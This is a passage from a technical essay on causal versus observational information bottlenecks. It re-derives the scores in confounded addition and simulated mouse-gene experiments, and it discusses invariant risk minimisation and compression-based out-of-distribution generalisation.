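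Whether a problem falls under this exclusion depends on what Y stands for. If Y is the label that an annotator types after looking at the image, the image causes Y and interventional relevance can be positive. It then includes the effect of everything in the image that influences the annotator. If annotators are more likely to call a blurry animal a cow when it stands on grass, the grass has a causal effect on the label, and a T with full interventional relevance will keep information about the grass.

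## Adding two inputs under a confounder

Simoes and colleagues used the parity system, in which Y depends only on whether X is odd or even, as a control for their tests on confounded systems. With no confounder, both bottlenecks sorted odd and even numbers into separate values of T.

It doesn't matter which value stands for "odd", so the comparison with the right answer has to ignore labels. Simoes and colleagues use the variation of information, H(T₁|T₂) + H(T₂|T₁), which adds up the uncertainty that remains about each representation when the other is known. Because the right answer here is a deterministic function of X, the sum is zero exactly when the two representations are the same up to relabelling.

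They varied the weight γ on relevance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At γ = 0, T should keep no information about X. As γ rises, interventional relevance should never fall. At γ = 1, T should match the right answer. The parity system passed all three checks.

Both methods succeed on the control, which is an easy problem. The observational search might still fail on a harder one, which matters for interpreting the next experiment.

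### The confounded system

The second system has two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a confounder W that is 0 or 3 with equal probability. The target is

Y = W + N(X₁ + X₂),

where N is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. With probability r the sum of the inputs reaches Y, and the rest of the time Y is just W. The main experiment uses r = 0.5.

X₂ is a fair coin flip. X₁ is also a fair coin flip, except that in one of W's two states it always equals 1 when X₂ does. Call this the linked state and the other one the free state. None of the scores below depends on which of them has W = 3. The four inputs then occur with these probabilities:

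| Input (X₁, X₂) | Sum | In the linked state | In the free state | Overall | Chance of the linked state, given the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

The last column shows the confounding. Observing (0,1) reveals that W is in the free state, and observing (1,1) makes the linked state more likely. Setting the inputs gives no such evidence, because it has no effect on W.

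The inputs affect Y only through their sum, so there are three causal classes: (0,0) on its own, (0,1) together with (1,0), and (1,1) on its own. If T has three values and compression has no weight, the causal optimum is the sum.

For each value of γ, Simoes and colleagues ran six searches that combined gradient descent with simulated annealing. In the full-relevance limit, the causal bottleneck recovered the sum in 98% of runs. They got similar results with two other noise settings.

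They also ran the observational bottleneck with the same noise as in the main experiment, and it did not find the sum. The encoder they report gives (0,0) and (0,1) the same value of T, and gives (1,0) and (1,1) each a separate value. They attribute this to the confounder, which makes (0,1) and (1,0) predict Y differently, so the observational method separates them although they have the same effect on Y.

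The encoder reduces control by merging (0,0) with (0,1), whose effects differ. It also separates (0,1) from (1,0), which have the same effect. That separation doesn't itself reduce control, but with only three values for four inputs, it forces the encoder to merge some other pair.

### Scoring the encoders by hand

The system is small enough that the reported result can be checked exactly. Y is at most 2 when W = 0 and at least 3 when W = 3, so Y determines W, and subtracting W from Y gives the inputs' contribution, N(X₁ + X₂). The entropy of Y is therefore the entropy of W plus the conditional entropy of the contribution given W.

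W adds 1 bit to H(Y). The contribution is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 5/8, 1/4 and 1/8 in the free state, and 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4 in the linked state. Its entropy is 1.299 bits in both states, so H(Y) = 1 + 1.299 = 2.299 bits.

The uncertainty that remains once the input is known differs between observing and setting it:

| Input | Entropy of Y when seen, bits | Entropy of Y when set, bits |
|---|---|---|
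| (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 1.918 | 2 |

When someone sets the input, W always accounts for 1 bit, and N adds another bit unless the sum is zero. Observing (0,1) removes the bit for W, and observing (1,1) removes a little of it.

Weighting the first column by how often each input occurs gives 1.594 bits, so the full input has an observational relevance of 2.299 − 1.594 = 0.704 bits (the figures are rounded). The uniform protocol weights all entries in the second column equally, which gives 1.75 bits and an interventional relevance of 0.549 bits. The difference, about 0.156 bits, is exactly the information that the inputs carry about W. This information is included in observational relevance because W is part of Y, but nobody can use it to change Y.

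Now let T be the sum, which merges (0,1) and (1,0). Interventional relevance stays at 0.549 bits because the two have the same effect. Observational relevance falls to 0.610 bits because T no longer distinguishes (1,0) from (0,1), the only input that identifies W with certainty.

When the reported encoder's value covers (0,0) and (0,1), observing that value leaves 1.459 bits of uncertainty about Y, and setting it leaves 1.811 bits. Averaging over all three values gives an observational relevance of 0.532 bits and an interventional relevance of 0.393 bits. These figures can be compared as shares because the uniform protocol happens to leave the entropy of Y unchanged in this system, which gives a constant T an interventional relevance of zero. The reported encoder keeps 72% of the available control.

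It also has less observational relevance than the sum (0.532 bits against 0.610), even though the search was supposed to maximise observational relevance.

### All six groupings

To find the true observational optimum, it is enough to compare a short list of encoders. Observational relevance is a convex function of the encoder, so a deterministic encoder always attains its maximum. Splitting a group never lowers relevance either, so an encoder has no reason to leave a value of T unused. That leaves the ways of sorting four inputs into three groups. Each of them merges one pair, and there are six pairs. (dit, a Python library for information theory, has a function that lists encoders in this way, one for each grouping, when there are few enough.)

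At r = 0.5 the scores are:

| Pair merged | I(X;T), bits | Observational relevance, bits | Interventional relevance, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) and (1,0), the sum | 1.561 | 0.610 | 0.549 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1.406 | 0.549 | 0.393 |
| (0,0) and (0,1), as reported | 1.561 | 0.532 | 0.393 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 1.299 | 0.520 | 0.393 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 1.500 | 0.424 | 0.299 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1.299 | 0.395 | 0.299 |

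Under the equations as printed, the sum is the best encoder for both objectives. An exact optimiser of the observational objective would have returned the sum, the same answer as the causal method, so the failure that Simoes and colleagues report at r = 0.5 does not come from that objective. The encoder they report ranks third of six.

Compression can't explain the discrepancy either. The reported encoder and the sum both sort the inputs into groups with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so both have a compression term of 1.561 bits. The sum does better on the observational objective for every positive β.

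Simoes and colleagues write that their result was to be expected because, whenever there is confounding, representations learned by the observational method do not capture the causally relevant aspects of X. This system is a counterexample to that general claim, because W confounds the inputs and Y, but the observational optimum still groups the inputs by their effects.

The observational method still gets the sizes of the effects wrong. It assigns the sum 0.610 bits, but the sum provides only 0.549 bits of control. Observing that the sum is 2 raises the probability of the linked state from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas setting the sum to 2 leaves it at 1/2. Someone who read P(Y|t) as the result of setting T would have the correct groups but would make wrong predictions for two of them.

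### Why the search may have missed the sum

One possible explanation is that the observational search stopped at a local optimum. The paper doesn't establish this, but the reported encoder is a local optimum of the observational objective.

In the full-relevance limit, moving a few cases of an input to another group helps only if that group's forecast for Y is closer to the input's own forecast, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than the current group's is. In the reported encoder, the forecast for (0,1) diverges by 0.79 bits from its own group's forecast and by 1 bit from that of the group containing (1,0). Moving a few cases of (0,1) to that group therefore worsens the score, even though moving all of them would produce the sum and raise relevance by 0.078 bits. Every other small change also worsens the score, so a gradient search that reached this encoder would stay there, as would the alternating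 algorithm of Tishby and colleagues.

The same test shows that five of the six groupings are local optima of the observational objective. The exception is the grouping that merges (0,1) with (1,1).

The causal objective is easier to search. In the reported encoder, the effect of (0,1) diverges by 0.21 bits from its own group's average effect and by zero from the effect of (1,0). Moving even a few cases of (0,1) into the group with (1,0) therefore improves the objective, so a causal search would not stop at this encoder. Of the six groupings, only the sum and the one that merges (0,0) with (1,1) have no better encoder close by. The causal search's 98% success rate is thus weak evidence that the same search would be reliable on the observational objective.

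One reason to doubt this explanation is that the local optimum is very shallow. As cases of (0,1) move towards the group containing (1,0), relevance falls by only about 0.002 bits and returns to its starting level once roughly 35% of them have moved. Simulated annealing is meant to get past obstacles like this. If the observational runs also used six searches and kept the best result, all six would have had to miss the sum.

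The code may also differ from the printed system. A different value of r would not explain the reported encoder, which is worse than the sum for every positive r. Merging (0,0) with (0,1) loses as much information about W as merging (1,0) with (0,1) does, and it also loses information about the sum whenever r is above zero. The equation for X₁ might differ, or the columns for X₁ and X₂ might have been swapped in the printed table of the encoder. With the columns swapped, the encoder would merge (0,0) with (1,0), which ranks second at r = 0.5. Rerunning the published code could test these guesses.

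### When the confounder changes the optimum

The observational objective can lose control in this system only if the inputs have a weaker influence on Y. The relevant comparison is between merging (0,1) with (1,0) and merging (0,0) with (1,0).

Merging (0,1) with (1,0) loses 0.094 bits of observational relevance. The loss is entirely information about W, so it doesn't depend on r.

Merging (0,0) with (1,0) loses no information about W, because both inputs leave the linked state at a probability of 1/2. It loses only information about whether the inputs contributed 0 or 1 to Y, and this shrinks as r falls. The loss is

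½[H(r/2) − ½H(r)],

where H(p) is again the entropy of a biased coin. At r = 0.5 this is 0.156 bits, and at r = 0.2 it is 0.054 bits. It equals 0.094 bits at r ≈ 0.33.

Below that threshold, the observational optimum merges (0,0) with (1,0) and gives (0,1) its own value. The scores at r = 0.2 are:

| Pair merged | Observational relevance, bits | Interventional relevance, bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) and (1,0), the sum | 0.267 | 0.206 |
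| (0,0) and (1,0) | 0.308 | 0.152 |

Optimizing the observational objective now sacrifices about a quarter of the available control to keep evidence about W. Simoes and colleagues had this failure in mind. Here the objective itself causes it, so a better search would not fix it.

It is also the right choice for someone who only wants to predict Y in data from the same source. When the sum rarely affects Y, knowing that W is in the free state helps predict Y more than knowing whether the sum is 0 or 1. The causal optimum remains the sum for every r above zero because the causal classes stay the same, but r changes how much a mistake matters.

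Whether confounding changes the representation depends on how many values T has and on how much the inputs reveal about the confounder compared with how strongly they affect the target. In this system, the inputs carry 0.156 bits about W at every r. At r = 0.5, this inflates the observational scores but does not change which three-valued encoder is best.

### A combination that never occurs

The causal calculations above used the equations to work out the effect of setting an input. Simoes and colleagues gave their search only the observed joint distribution and the knowledge that W is suitable for back-door adjustment. W meets the graphical conditions, but the data lack one combination of values that the adjustment needs.

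The effect of setting the inputs to (0,1) is

P(y|do(0,1)) = ½ P(y|(0,1), free) + ½ P(y|(0,1), linked).

In the linked state, X₁ is 1 whenever X₂ is 1, so (0,1) never occurs there. The last term is undefined in the observed distribution, as some terms were for the bar images.

A rival model could assume that the inputs (0,1) contribute nothing to Y in the linked state and leave everything else the same. It would predict the same observed data, because (0,1) never occurs in that state. But setting (0,1) would now act like (1,0) half the time and like (0,0) the other half, so the system would have four causal classes. With r = 0.5 and three values for T, merging (0,1) with (0,0), which was reported as the observational method's mistake, would keep as much control as merging it with (1,0), which gives the sum.

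The original equations rule out the rival, because N works the same way in both states. An analyst might reasonably assume this, since (1,0) has the same distribution of contributions in both states, but it is an assumption about the mechanism, beyond the choice of W as the adjustment variable. The code has to fill the empty cell, and whether it recovers the sum depends partly on how it does so. For example, if it dropped the missing term and rescaled the rest, the sum would tie with the grouping that merges (0,0) and (1,0).

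The 98% figure is therefore good evidence that the search can optimise the causal objective given a suitable table of effects. It is weaker evidence that the method can obtain such a table from observed data under confounding this strong. An experimenter could fill the gap by setting the inputs to (0,1) many times, regardless of W, and recording Y.

### Giving T a fourth value

The observational method can lose control here only because T has fewer values than there are inputs. If T had four values and compression had no weight, the optimal T would copy the input, because each input gives a different forecast for Y and merging any two would lose observational relevance.

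The copy has an observational relevance of 0.704 bits and an interventional relevance of 0.549 bits, the same as the sum's interventional relevance. The two interventional relevances are equal for every r, so a fourth value restores full control even below the threshold of r = 0.33, where the three-valued observational optimum loses some control.

Copying the input takes 1.906 bits, while keeping only the sum takes 1.561. The extra 0.344 bits distinguish (0,1) from (1,0). This distinction adds 0.094 bits of observational relevance, all of it about W, and no interventional relevance.

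Under the observational objective, the copy scores better than the sum once β exceeds 0.344/0.094, or about 3.6. Under the causal objective, the sum scores better for every finite β, because the copy's extra bits never increase the relevance term. In the full-relevance limit the two score equally under the causal objective, so a causal search with four values might also return the copy. Someone who doesn't know the number of causal classes in advance would need to give compression some weight to discover that two of the values are redundant.

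An analyst with the four-valued observational representation could also obtain the sum by estimating the effect of setting each value of T and merging the values whose effects are equal. This works because the observational classes subdivide the causal ones here. It still requires the effect of (0,1), whose cell is empty, so it has the same problem as the causal search.

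## Interacting gene mutations in mice

In the addition experiment, the best three-valued representation was the same under both objectives. Simoes and colleagues ran a second confounded experiment, on a simulated mouse gene, in which the best representation differs between the objectives. This experiment has more inputs than the addition experiment, and the effect of one input depends on the others.

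### The simulated gene

The input X records whether each of four positions in the gene carries a mutation, which gives 16 possible inputs. The target Y is body mass. The confounder S is the mouse's strain, with half the mice from a heavier laboratory strain (S = 1) and half from a lighter wild-derived one (S = 0). In arbitrary units,

Y = X₁ + X₂ + (2 − X₃)X₁X₂ + S + N,

where the noise N is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

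Mutation 1 or mutation 2 alone adds 1 unit of body mass. Together they add 4, twice the sum of their separate effects. Geneticists call this kind of interaction epistasis. Mutation 3 reduces the joint effect of mutations 1 and 2 from 4 to 3 when both are present, and otherwise does nothing. Mutation 4 has no effect. The 16 inputs therefore form four causal classes, which add 0, 1, 3 and 4 units.

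Mutations 1 and 2 each occur in 30% of mice, independently of each other and of strain. Mutations 3 and 4 each occur in 70% of wild-derived mice and 30% of laboratory mice, so mice with either mutation are more likely to be from the lighter, wild-derived strain. Mice with mutation 4 weigh about 0.41 units less on average than mice without it, although the mutation has no effect on weight. For mutation 3 the difference is 0.49 units, of which the mutation causes only 0.09. Testing the mutations one at a time would therefore make mutations 3 and 4 look almost equally effective at reducing weight.

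### Population structure

The confounding in this example mimics a well-known problem in genetics. Geneticists search for the causes of a trait by testing a very large number of genetic variants for correlation with it. If the sample contains groups with different ancestry, which geneticists call population structure, and the trait also differs between the groups, many variants that have no effect on the trait will correlate with it.

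Sul, Martin and Eskin (2018) demonstrate this with real mice in *Population structure in genetic studies*. They used 32 classical laboratory strains, descended mostly from pet mice, and 6 strains descended from wild-caught mice. The laboratory strains are much heavier. When they tested 140,000 variants one at a time, nearly half were significantly associated with body weight. Because the two groups have separate histories, many variants distinguish them, and each of these variants has the same correlation with body weight, whether or not it affects weight.

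They removed nearly all of the excess associations by using a mixed model, which adds a random term to the regression. The model assumes that strains sharing much of their genome have similar values of this term, so it can explain why related strains have similar weights without attributing the similarity to the variant being tested. The strongest remaining association was on chromosome 8, in a region that earlier work had linked to body weight, but the association did not reach significance.

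Mouse geneticists still take precautions of this kind. *JAX Animal Behavior System (JABS)* (2026), a study of mouse behaviour, used a mixed model and analysed only classical laboratory strains, excluding wild-derived ones. But a mixed model that tests one variant at a time estimates a single additive effect for each variant. It would not reveal that mutation 3 matters only in mice that carry mutations 1 and 2, whereas a representation of all four positions could.

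### The two searches

Simoes and colleagues gave T four values, one for each causal class. For each weight γ on relevance, they ran twelve searches like those in the addition experiment, with step sizes from 1 to 10,000. The steps had to be large because the gradients were small.

In the full-relevance limit, the causal method recovered the four causal classes. It also passed the other two checks from the parity experiment. The results were similar for three other noise settings. The observational method never found the causal classes.

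The next table shows the representation that the observational method learned at γ = 1. The table groups the 16 inputs into ten rows. The values of T are arbitrary labels.

| Mutations 1 and 2 | Mutations 3 and 4 | Contribution to body mass | Chance of the laboratory strain, given the input | Share of mice | T learned by the observational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 0 | 0.84 | 14.2% | 1 |
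| Neither | One of them | 0 | 0.50 | 20.6% | 1 |
| Neither | Both | 0 | 0.16 | 14.2% | 0 |
| One of them | Neither | 1 | 0.84 | 12.2% | 3 |
| One of them | One of them | 1 | 0.50 | 17.6% | 3 |
| One of them | Both | 1 | 0.16 | 12.2% | 3 |
| Both | Neither | 4 | 0.84 | 2.6% | 2 |
| Both | Only 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.9% | 2 |
| Both | Only 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.9% | 2 |
| Both | Both | 3 | 0.16 | 2.6% | 2 |

Mutation 3 affects body mass only in mice that have both mutations 1 and 2. These mice are in the last four rows, which all have T = 2, so T does not indicate whether they also have mutation 3. In mice with neither mutation 1 nor mutation 2, mutation 3 has no effect on body mass, but adding it changes T from 1 to 0 if mutation 4 is present. Adding mutation 4 also changes T from 1 to 0 in these mice if mutation 3 is present, although mutation 4 never affects body mass.

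### Ten distributions and four values

The reason lies in what mutations 3 and 4 reveal about strain. Half the mice belong to each strain, so by Bayes' rule a mouse with neither of these mutations comes from the laboratory strain with probability

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.84.

With both mutations the probability is 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.16. With exactly one, the evidence cancels and the probability is 0.5.

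The distribution of Y given an observed input depends on the input's contribution and on this probability. Mice with neither mutation 1 nor mutation 2 can have any of the three strain probabilities, and so can mice with exactly one of them, which gives six distributions. If both are present, the contribution also depends on mutation 3. If mutation 3 is absent, the contribution is 4 and the strain probability is 0.84 or 0.5. If it is present, the contribution is 3 and the strain probability is 0.5 or 0.16. These four distributions bring the total to ten, one per row of the table.

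The four causal classes thus split into ten observational classes, as expected from the work of Chalupka and colleagues. Ten values of T would preserve all 0.975 bits that the input carries about Y. With only four values, the observational method must merge some classes, losing the distinctions that help least with prediction.

Two steps turn the causal classes into the reported table. The first merges the two classes of double mutants, which frees a value of T but reduces observational relevance by 0.055 bits. The second uses that value to separate the mice in the third row from those in the first two, which adds 0.058 bits, for a net gain of only 0.003 bits.

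Mutation 3 has a large effect in double mutants, and merging them adds 0.61 bits of uncertainty about each one's body mass. But they make up only 9% of mice, so the average increase across all mice is 0.055 bits. Separating the unmutated mice by strain removes 0.12 bits of uncertainty for each one, and because they make up 49% of mice, the average reduction is slightly larger, at about 0.059 bits. The observational score multiplies the value of a distinction by how often it arises. This is the right way to score average prediction, but it can hide a strong effect in a rare group.

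If mutations 1 and 2 each became slightly more common, raising the share of double mutants from 9% to about 9.4%, the causal classes would score higher than the reported table.

### A better observational table

It would be premature to blame the objective on the strength of a 0.003-bit difference, particularly since the search in the addition experiment seems to have stopped short of the optimum. The search stopped short here too, but a better one would not have found the causal classes. At least one other table scores clearly higher than both:

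| Four-valued T | I(X;T), bits | Observational relevance, bits | Interventional relevance, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal classes | 1.433 | 0.807 | 0.798 |
| The reported table | 1.768 | 0.810 | 0.697 |
| A higher-scoring table | 1.870 | 0.837 | 0.625 |

The higher-scoring table also merges all the double mutants. It gives the same value of T to mice with none of the four mutations and to mice with mutations 3 and 4 plus one of mutations 1 and 2. Mice with no mutations mostly come from the heavier strain and get no contribution from the gene. Mice in the second group mostly come from the lighter strain and get a contribution of 1. The average masses of the two groups, 0.94 and 1.26 units, are close enough that merging them is sensible for prediction, even though the gene's contribution differs between them.

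The reported table is a local optimum. Mice with exactly one of mutations 1 and 2 occasionally have a mass of 3, but mice with neither never do. If the search moves even a few single mutants into a group of unmutated mice, that group's forecast gives almost no probability to a mass of 3, and the score falls steeply when one occurs. The search would have to move many mice at once to reach the higher-scoring table.

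The interventional scores in the table understate how much control the observational representations keep. In this system, a constant T has an interventional relevance of −0.329 bits, because the uniform protocol makes double mutants more common and body mass more variable. Relative to that baseline, the reported table keeps 91% of the available control and the higher-scoring table keeps 85%. The reported table loses only the information about mutation 3's protective effect.

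Compression would have helped the observational bottleneck favor the causal classes. Distinguishing the two kinds of double mutant adds only 0.09 bits to I(X;T) because there are so few of these mice, whereas separating the unmutated mice by strain adds 0.43 bits for almost the same gain in relevance. At γ = 0.8 (β = 4), the causal classes have the best observational score of the three tables. The reported table scores better than they do only when β exceeds about 100, and the higher-scoring table only when β exceeds about 14. Limiting the number of values works differently, because a rare distinction uses up as many values as a common one.

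### Adjustment or equal weights

The causal objective replaces P(Y|x) with P(Y|do(x)). It also gives all 16 inputs the same weight, which raises the share of double mutants from 9% to 25%. Either change alone would be enough to recover the causal classes here.

If the effects are correct, any weights work as long as every input has a nonzero weight. Separating mice by mutation 4 gains nothing once the strain is adjusted for, so the fourth value is better used to separate mice by a difference in effects, even a very rare one.

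Suppose the weights are equal and an analyst ignores strain, running the causal search on P(Y|x) as if it were P(Y|do(x)). Setting T to the causal classes leaves an average of 1.217 bits of uncertainty about Y, compared with 1.337 bits for the reported table and 1.306 for the higher-scoring one. No other four-valued table leaves less uncertainty than the causal classes, so a perfect search would return them even without adjusting for the confounder.

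The causal method's success shows that the search can handle 16 inputs with interactions, but not that the back-door adjustment was responsible for finding the classes, because a method without it could have passed the same test. The adjustment is still needed to estimate the effect sizes correctly. Without it, the analyst would estimate that mutation 3 lowers the mass of double mutants by 1.34 units, when the true figure is 1.

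### Choosing which mutation to change

Simoes and colleagues suggest that a researcher could use T to decide how to intervene on the genes. T's labels have no order, so the researcher also needs P(Y|do(t)) for each value. With the causal representation, setting T to its four values gives average body masses of 0.6, 1.6, 3.6 and 4.6 units.

A mouse with mutations 1 and 2 but not 3 is in the heaviest class. Reversing either mutation 1 or 2 would lower its expected mass by 3 units. Adding mutation 3 would lower it by 1 unit, which could be useful if mutations 1 and 2 are hard to reverse. Changing mutation 4 leaves T the same, so there is no reason to try it. The same is true of changing mutation 3 in a mouse that lacks mutation 1 or 2.

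The observational representation would mislead the same researcher. Adding mutation 3 to the double mutant is the only useful edit other than reversing mutations 1 and 2, but it leaves T unchanged and so appears to do nothing. In a mouse that has only mutation 3, adding mutation 4 changes T from 1 to 0. The average observed mass is 0.74 units for T = 1 and 0.26 for T = 0, so this edit appears to reduce mass by about half a unit, although it would have no effect.

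This advantage depends on giving T enough values. If T had only three, the causal method would also merge the double mutants, because merging them loses only 0.10 bits of control, less than merging any other two causal classes. The researcher would then overlook mutation 3 despite having used the right objective. In the simulation, the correct number of values was known in advance.

### From the simulation to real mice

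The search used the joint distribution of mutations, strain and body mass in a system with known equations. Real data would add sampling error, and Simoes and colleagues do not analyse how much of it the method can tolerate. Unlike in the addition experiment, every input occurs in both strains, so the adjustment is defined for every input. But some combinations of input and strain are very rare. Only 0.4% of mice, or about four in a sample of 1,000, are laboratory mice with all four mutations. The uniform protocol weights the input with all four mutations the same as the input with none, which is more than five times as common, so errors in the rarest combinations could change the learned classes.

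Real strains can also differ more sharply than the simulated ones. Many variants in Sul and colleagues' data separate the two groups of strains. If a variant occurs in every wild-derived mouse and in no laboratory mouse, the back-door formula has empty cells, as it did in the addition experiment.

The simulation also assumes that strain is recorded. Studies of people usually have to infer ancestry from the genome, and do so imperfectly. *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies* (Hanson, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tested this using how far north in the United Kingdom a person was born, a trait that genes do not determine. In genetic data from 279,390 people, the inflation factor, which measures excess associations and should be 1, was 6.69 without adjustment. Adjusting for the main axes of genetic variation reduced it to 1.22, and adjusting for a finer measure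 of shared ancestry reduced it to 1.01. Even then, some individual rare variants were strongly associated with birthplace.

The bias from confounding is often modest. Hanson and colleagues re-estimated 1,939 published associations between rare variants and traits by comparing siblings. Overall, the two sets of estimates agreed closely, but for height the sibling estimates were only about 0.71 times as large as the published ones. Earlier studies of height also contained small biases of this sort. In *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) describe how these biases add up when researchers combine many variants into one score. A representation of many genes might accumulate them similarly.

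Sibling comparisons work because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. Siblings have the same ancestry, so ancestry cannot explain the genetic differences between them. *Family-based genome-wide association study designs for increased power and robustness* (2025) reports a simulation of two subpopulations in which no gene affected the trait but subpopulation explained half of its variation. Standard estimates were biased, while sibling comparisons had no detectable bias. Crossing two mouse strains and comparing littermates in later generations would apply the same principle and could supply the effects that the causal bottleneck needs when strain is unrecorded or some combinations of strain and genotype have no mice.

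A wrong choice of adjustment variables is harder to notice. For instance, if mutations 1 and 2 acted by increasing appetite, an analyst who adjusted for food intake would remove part of the effect that T is meant to capture, but the search would still return four tidy classes. Benning and colleagues know of no general method for detecting and measuring confounding in genetic association data, so the analyst has to justify the adjustment set with knowledge of the biology or an experiment.

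## Compression and invariance across several training environments

Computing the causal bottleneck requires knowing the effect of setting each input, which takes an experiment or a measured confounder. Neither is realistic for photographs, since nobody can list everything that influences both the animal in a photograph and the background. But people often have data from several environments, such as countries, hospitals or camera locations. Spurious correlations may differ between environments while causal mechanisms stay the same. Comparing environments can therefore show which correlations are unstable, and an ordinary compression penalty can remove some of the spurious features the comparison misses.

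### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates invariance across environments with pictures of cows and camels. In one country, 80% of cow pictures show grass, and in another 90% do. If camels are as common as cows and stand on sand in the same proportions, a grassy picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data, which gives 0.85 and hides the difference. The animal's shape indicates a cow equally reliably in both countries.

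Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation T on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment. Let R_e(w,Φ) be the average loss in environment e when the encoder Φ computes T from X and the classifier w predicts Y from T. The method minimises

Σ_e R_e(w,Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(·,Φ) in every training environment e.

With the logarithmic loss, the best classifier outputs P(Y|t), so the condition requires P(Y|t) to be the same in every environment where t occurs. Shape satisfies this condition, but grass does not. A constant T can also satisfy it, but it predicts Y badly.

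The condition is hard to enforce because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the predictor's outputs by a number w and penalise the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to w, at w = 1. If the derivative is not zero, rescaling the outputs would lower the loss in that environment, so the predictor was not optimal there. A predictor that outputs 0.85 whenever grass is present is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, and the squared derivatives penalise both errors.

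Their regression example shows what invariance can do that compression cannot. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

The noise in X₂ has variance 1, while X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because X₂ reflects the noise in Y and X₁ does not. X₂ is informative even when X₁ is known, so there is no particular reason for a compression penalty to remove it. Regressing on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments, and no other regression on these inputs has stable, useful weights. For linear regression, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the method finds the predictor with the lowest worst-case error if there are more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions and the environments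 differ enough.

### Where invariance is not enough

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that this guarantee does not carry over to classification. In their simplest example, which is essentially the earlier system of two binary inputs, Y equals X₁, and X₂ usually agrees with X₁, but how often depends on the environment. Since X₁ determines Y, P(Y|x₁,x₂) is the same in every environment, so a T that copies both inputs satisfies the invariance condition.

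Suppose a linear classifier predicts Y = 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds (w₁ + w₂)/2. It classifies all four input pairs correctly whenever w₁ > |w₂|. With weights of 1 and 0.8, for example, the threshold is 0.9, so the classifier predicts Y = 1 exactly when x₁ = 1. If the loss counts only errors, this classifier is optimal in every environment, so requiring invariance does not favor w₂ = 0, even with infinitely many environments.

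The extra weight is harmless if the test data contain only the same four pairs. But suppose X₂ measures how green the background is, and a test picture of a camel is twice as green as any training picture. The score is then 1.6, and the classifier predicts a cow.

Compression removes the extra weight for the same reason that it removed X₂ in the original example. For a deterministic encoder, I(X;T) equals H(T). With 90% agreement, the score's entropy is 1.469 bits when w₂ is not zero but only 1 bit when w₂ is zero.

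Ahuja and colleagues call causal features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about Y once they are known, and partially informative otherwise. They expect causal features to be fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators look at the animal and ignore the background. Blurry pictures, like the one of an animal on grass mentioned earlier, are an exception.

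### The theorem and its proof

The general result is about linear classification. X is an invertible linear mixture of causal features F and spurious features G. A hyperplane divides the values of F into two classes, and label noise, independent of everything else, flips the class with probability q < 1/2. No classifier can have an error rate below q. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

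- In training, F is bounded and keeps some distance from the hyperplane.
- Every value that F takes at test time also occurs in some training environment.
- In training, G = MF + E, where M is a fixed matrix and E is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of F.

The second assumption is called support overlap. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success without such a restriction. Because F leaves a gap between the classes in training, many hyperplanes fit the data equally well, and test points where these hyperplanes disagree could belong to either class. The theorem does not restrict the values of G at test time.

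The method picks the classifier whose score has the lowest entropy among those with an average training error of at most q. It can be used with or without the invariance condition, and in both cases the chosen classifier ignores G and has error q in every test environment. The proof assumes that an optimal classifier uses G and derives a contradiction.

1. Write the score as a·F + b·G with b ≠ 0. Substituting for G turns it into (a + bM)·F + b·E.

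2. The classifier has error q in every training environment. That is the minimum, so it must agree with the true hyperplane on every input that occurs in training.

3. Take a value of F on the positive side. The score is at least zero for every value of E. Since E averages zero, b·E is zero or negative for at least one of those values, so (a + bM)·F must be at least zero by itself. The same reasoning works on the negative side. Dropping b·E therefore changes no prediction.

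4. The two parts of the score are independent and neither is constant. The sum of two such variables has strictly more entropy than either one, so dropping b·E lowers the entropy without adding any errors. The original classifier was therefore not optimal, and an optimal one must have b = 0.

5. A classifier with b = 0 reads only F. It agrees with the true hyperplane on every training value of F, and by support overlap the test values are among these.

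Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation lack step 4. They may leave a small weight on G that changes no training prediction but makes a correct prediction wrong when G is large enough at test time.

The proof does not rely on comparing environments. A classifier that reaches the minimum error in every environment automatically satisfies the invariance condition, so one environment would be enough. When the causal features are fully informative, the result comes from compression alone.

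### When the environments matter

Compression can pick the wrong feature when the label contains noise that a spurious feature reflects. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two fair causal bits and a label Y that records whether they differ, but is sometimes randomly flipped. A third, spurious bit copies Y with random flips of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that Y is flipped 25% of the time, and the copy is flipped 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in another. Keeping both causal bits takes 2 bits and predicts Y correctly 75% of the time. Keeping the copy takes 1 bit and predicts Y correctly 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the environment. Accuracy and compression both favor the copy, so the only reason to reject it is that its relationship to Y changes between environments.

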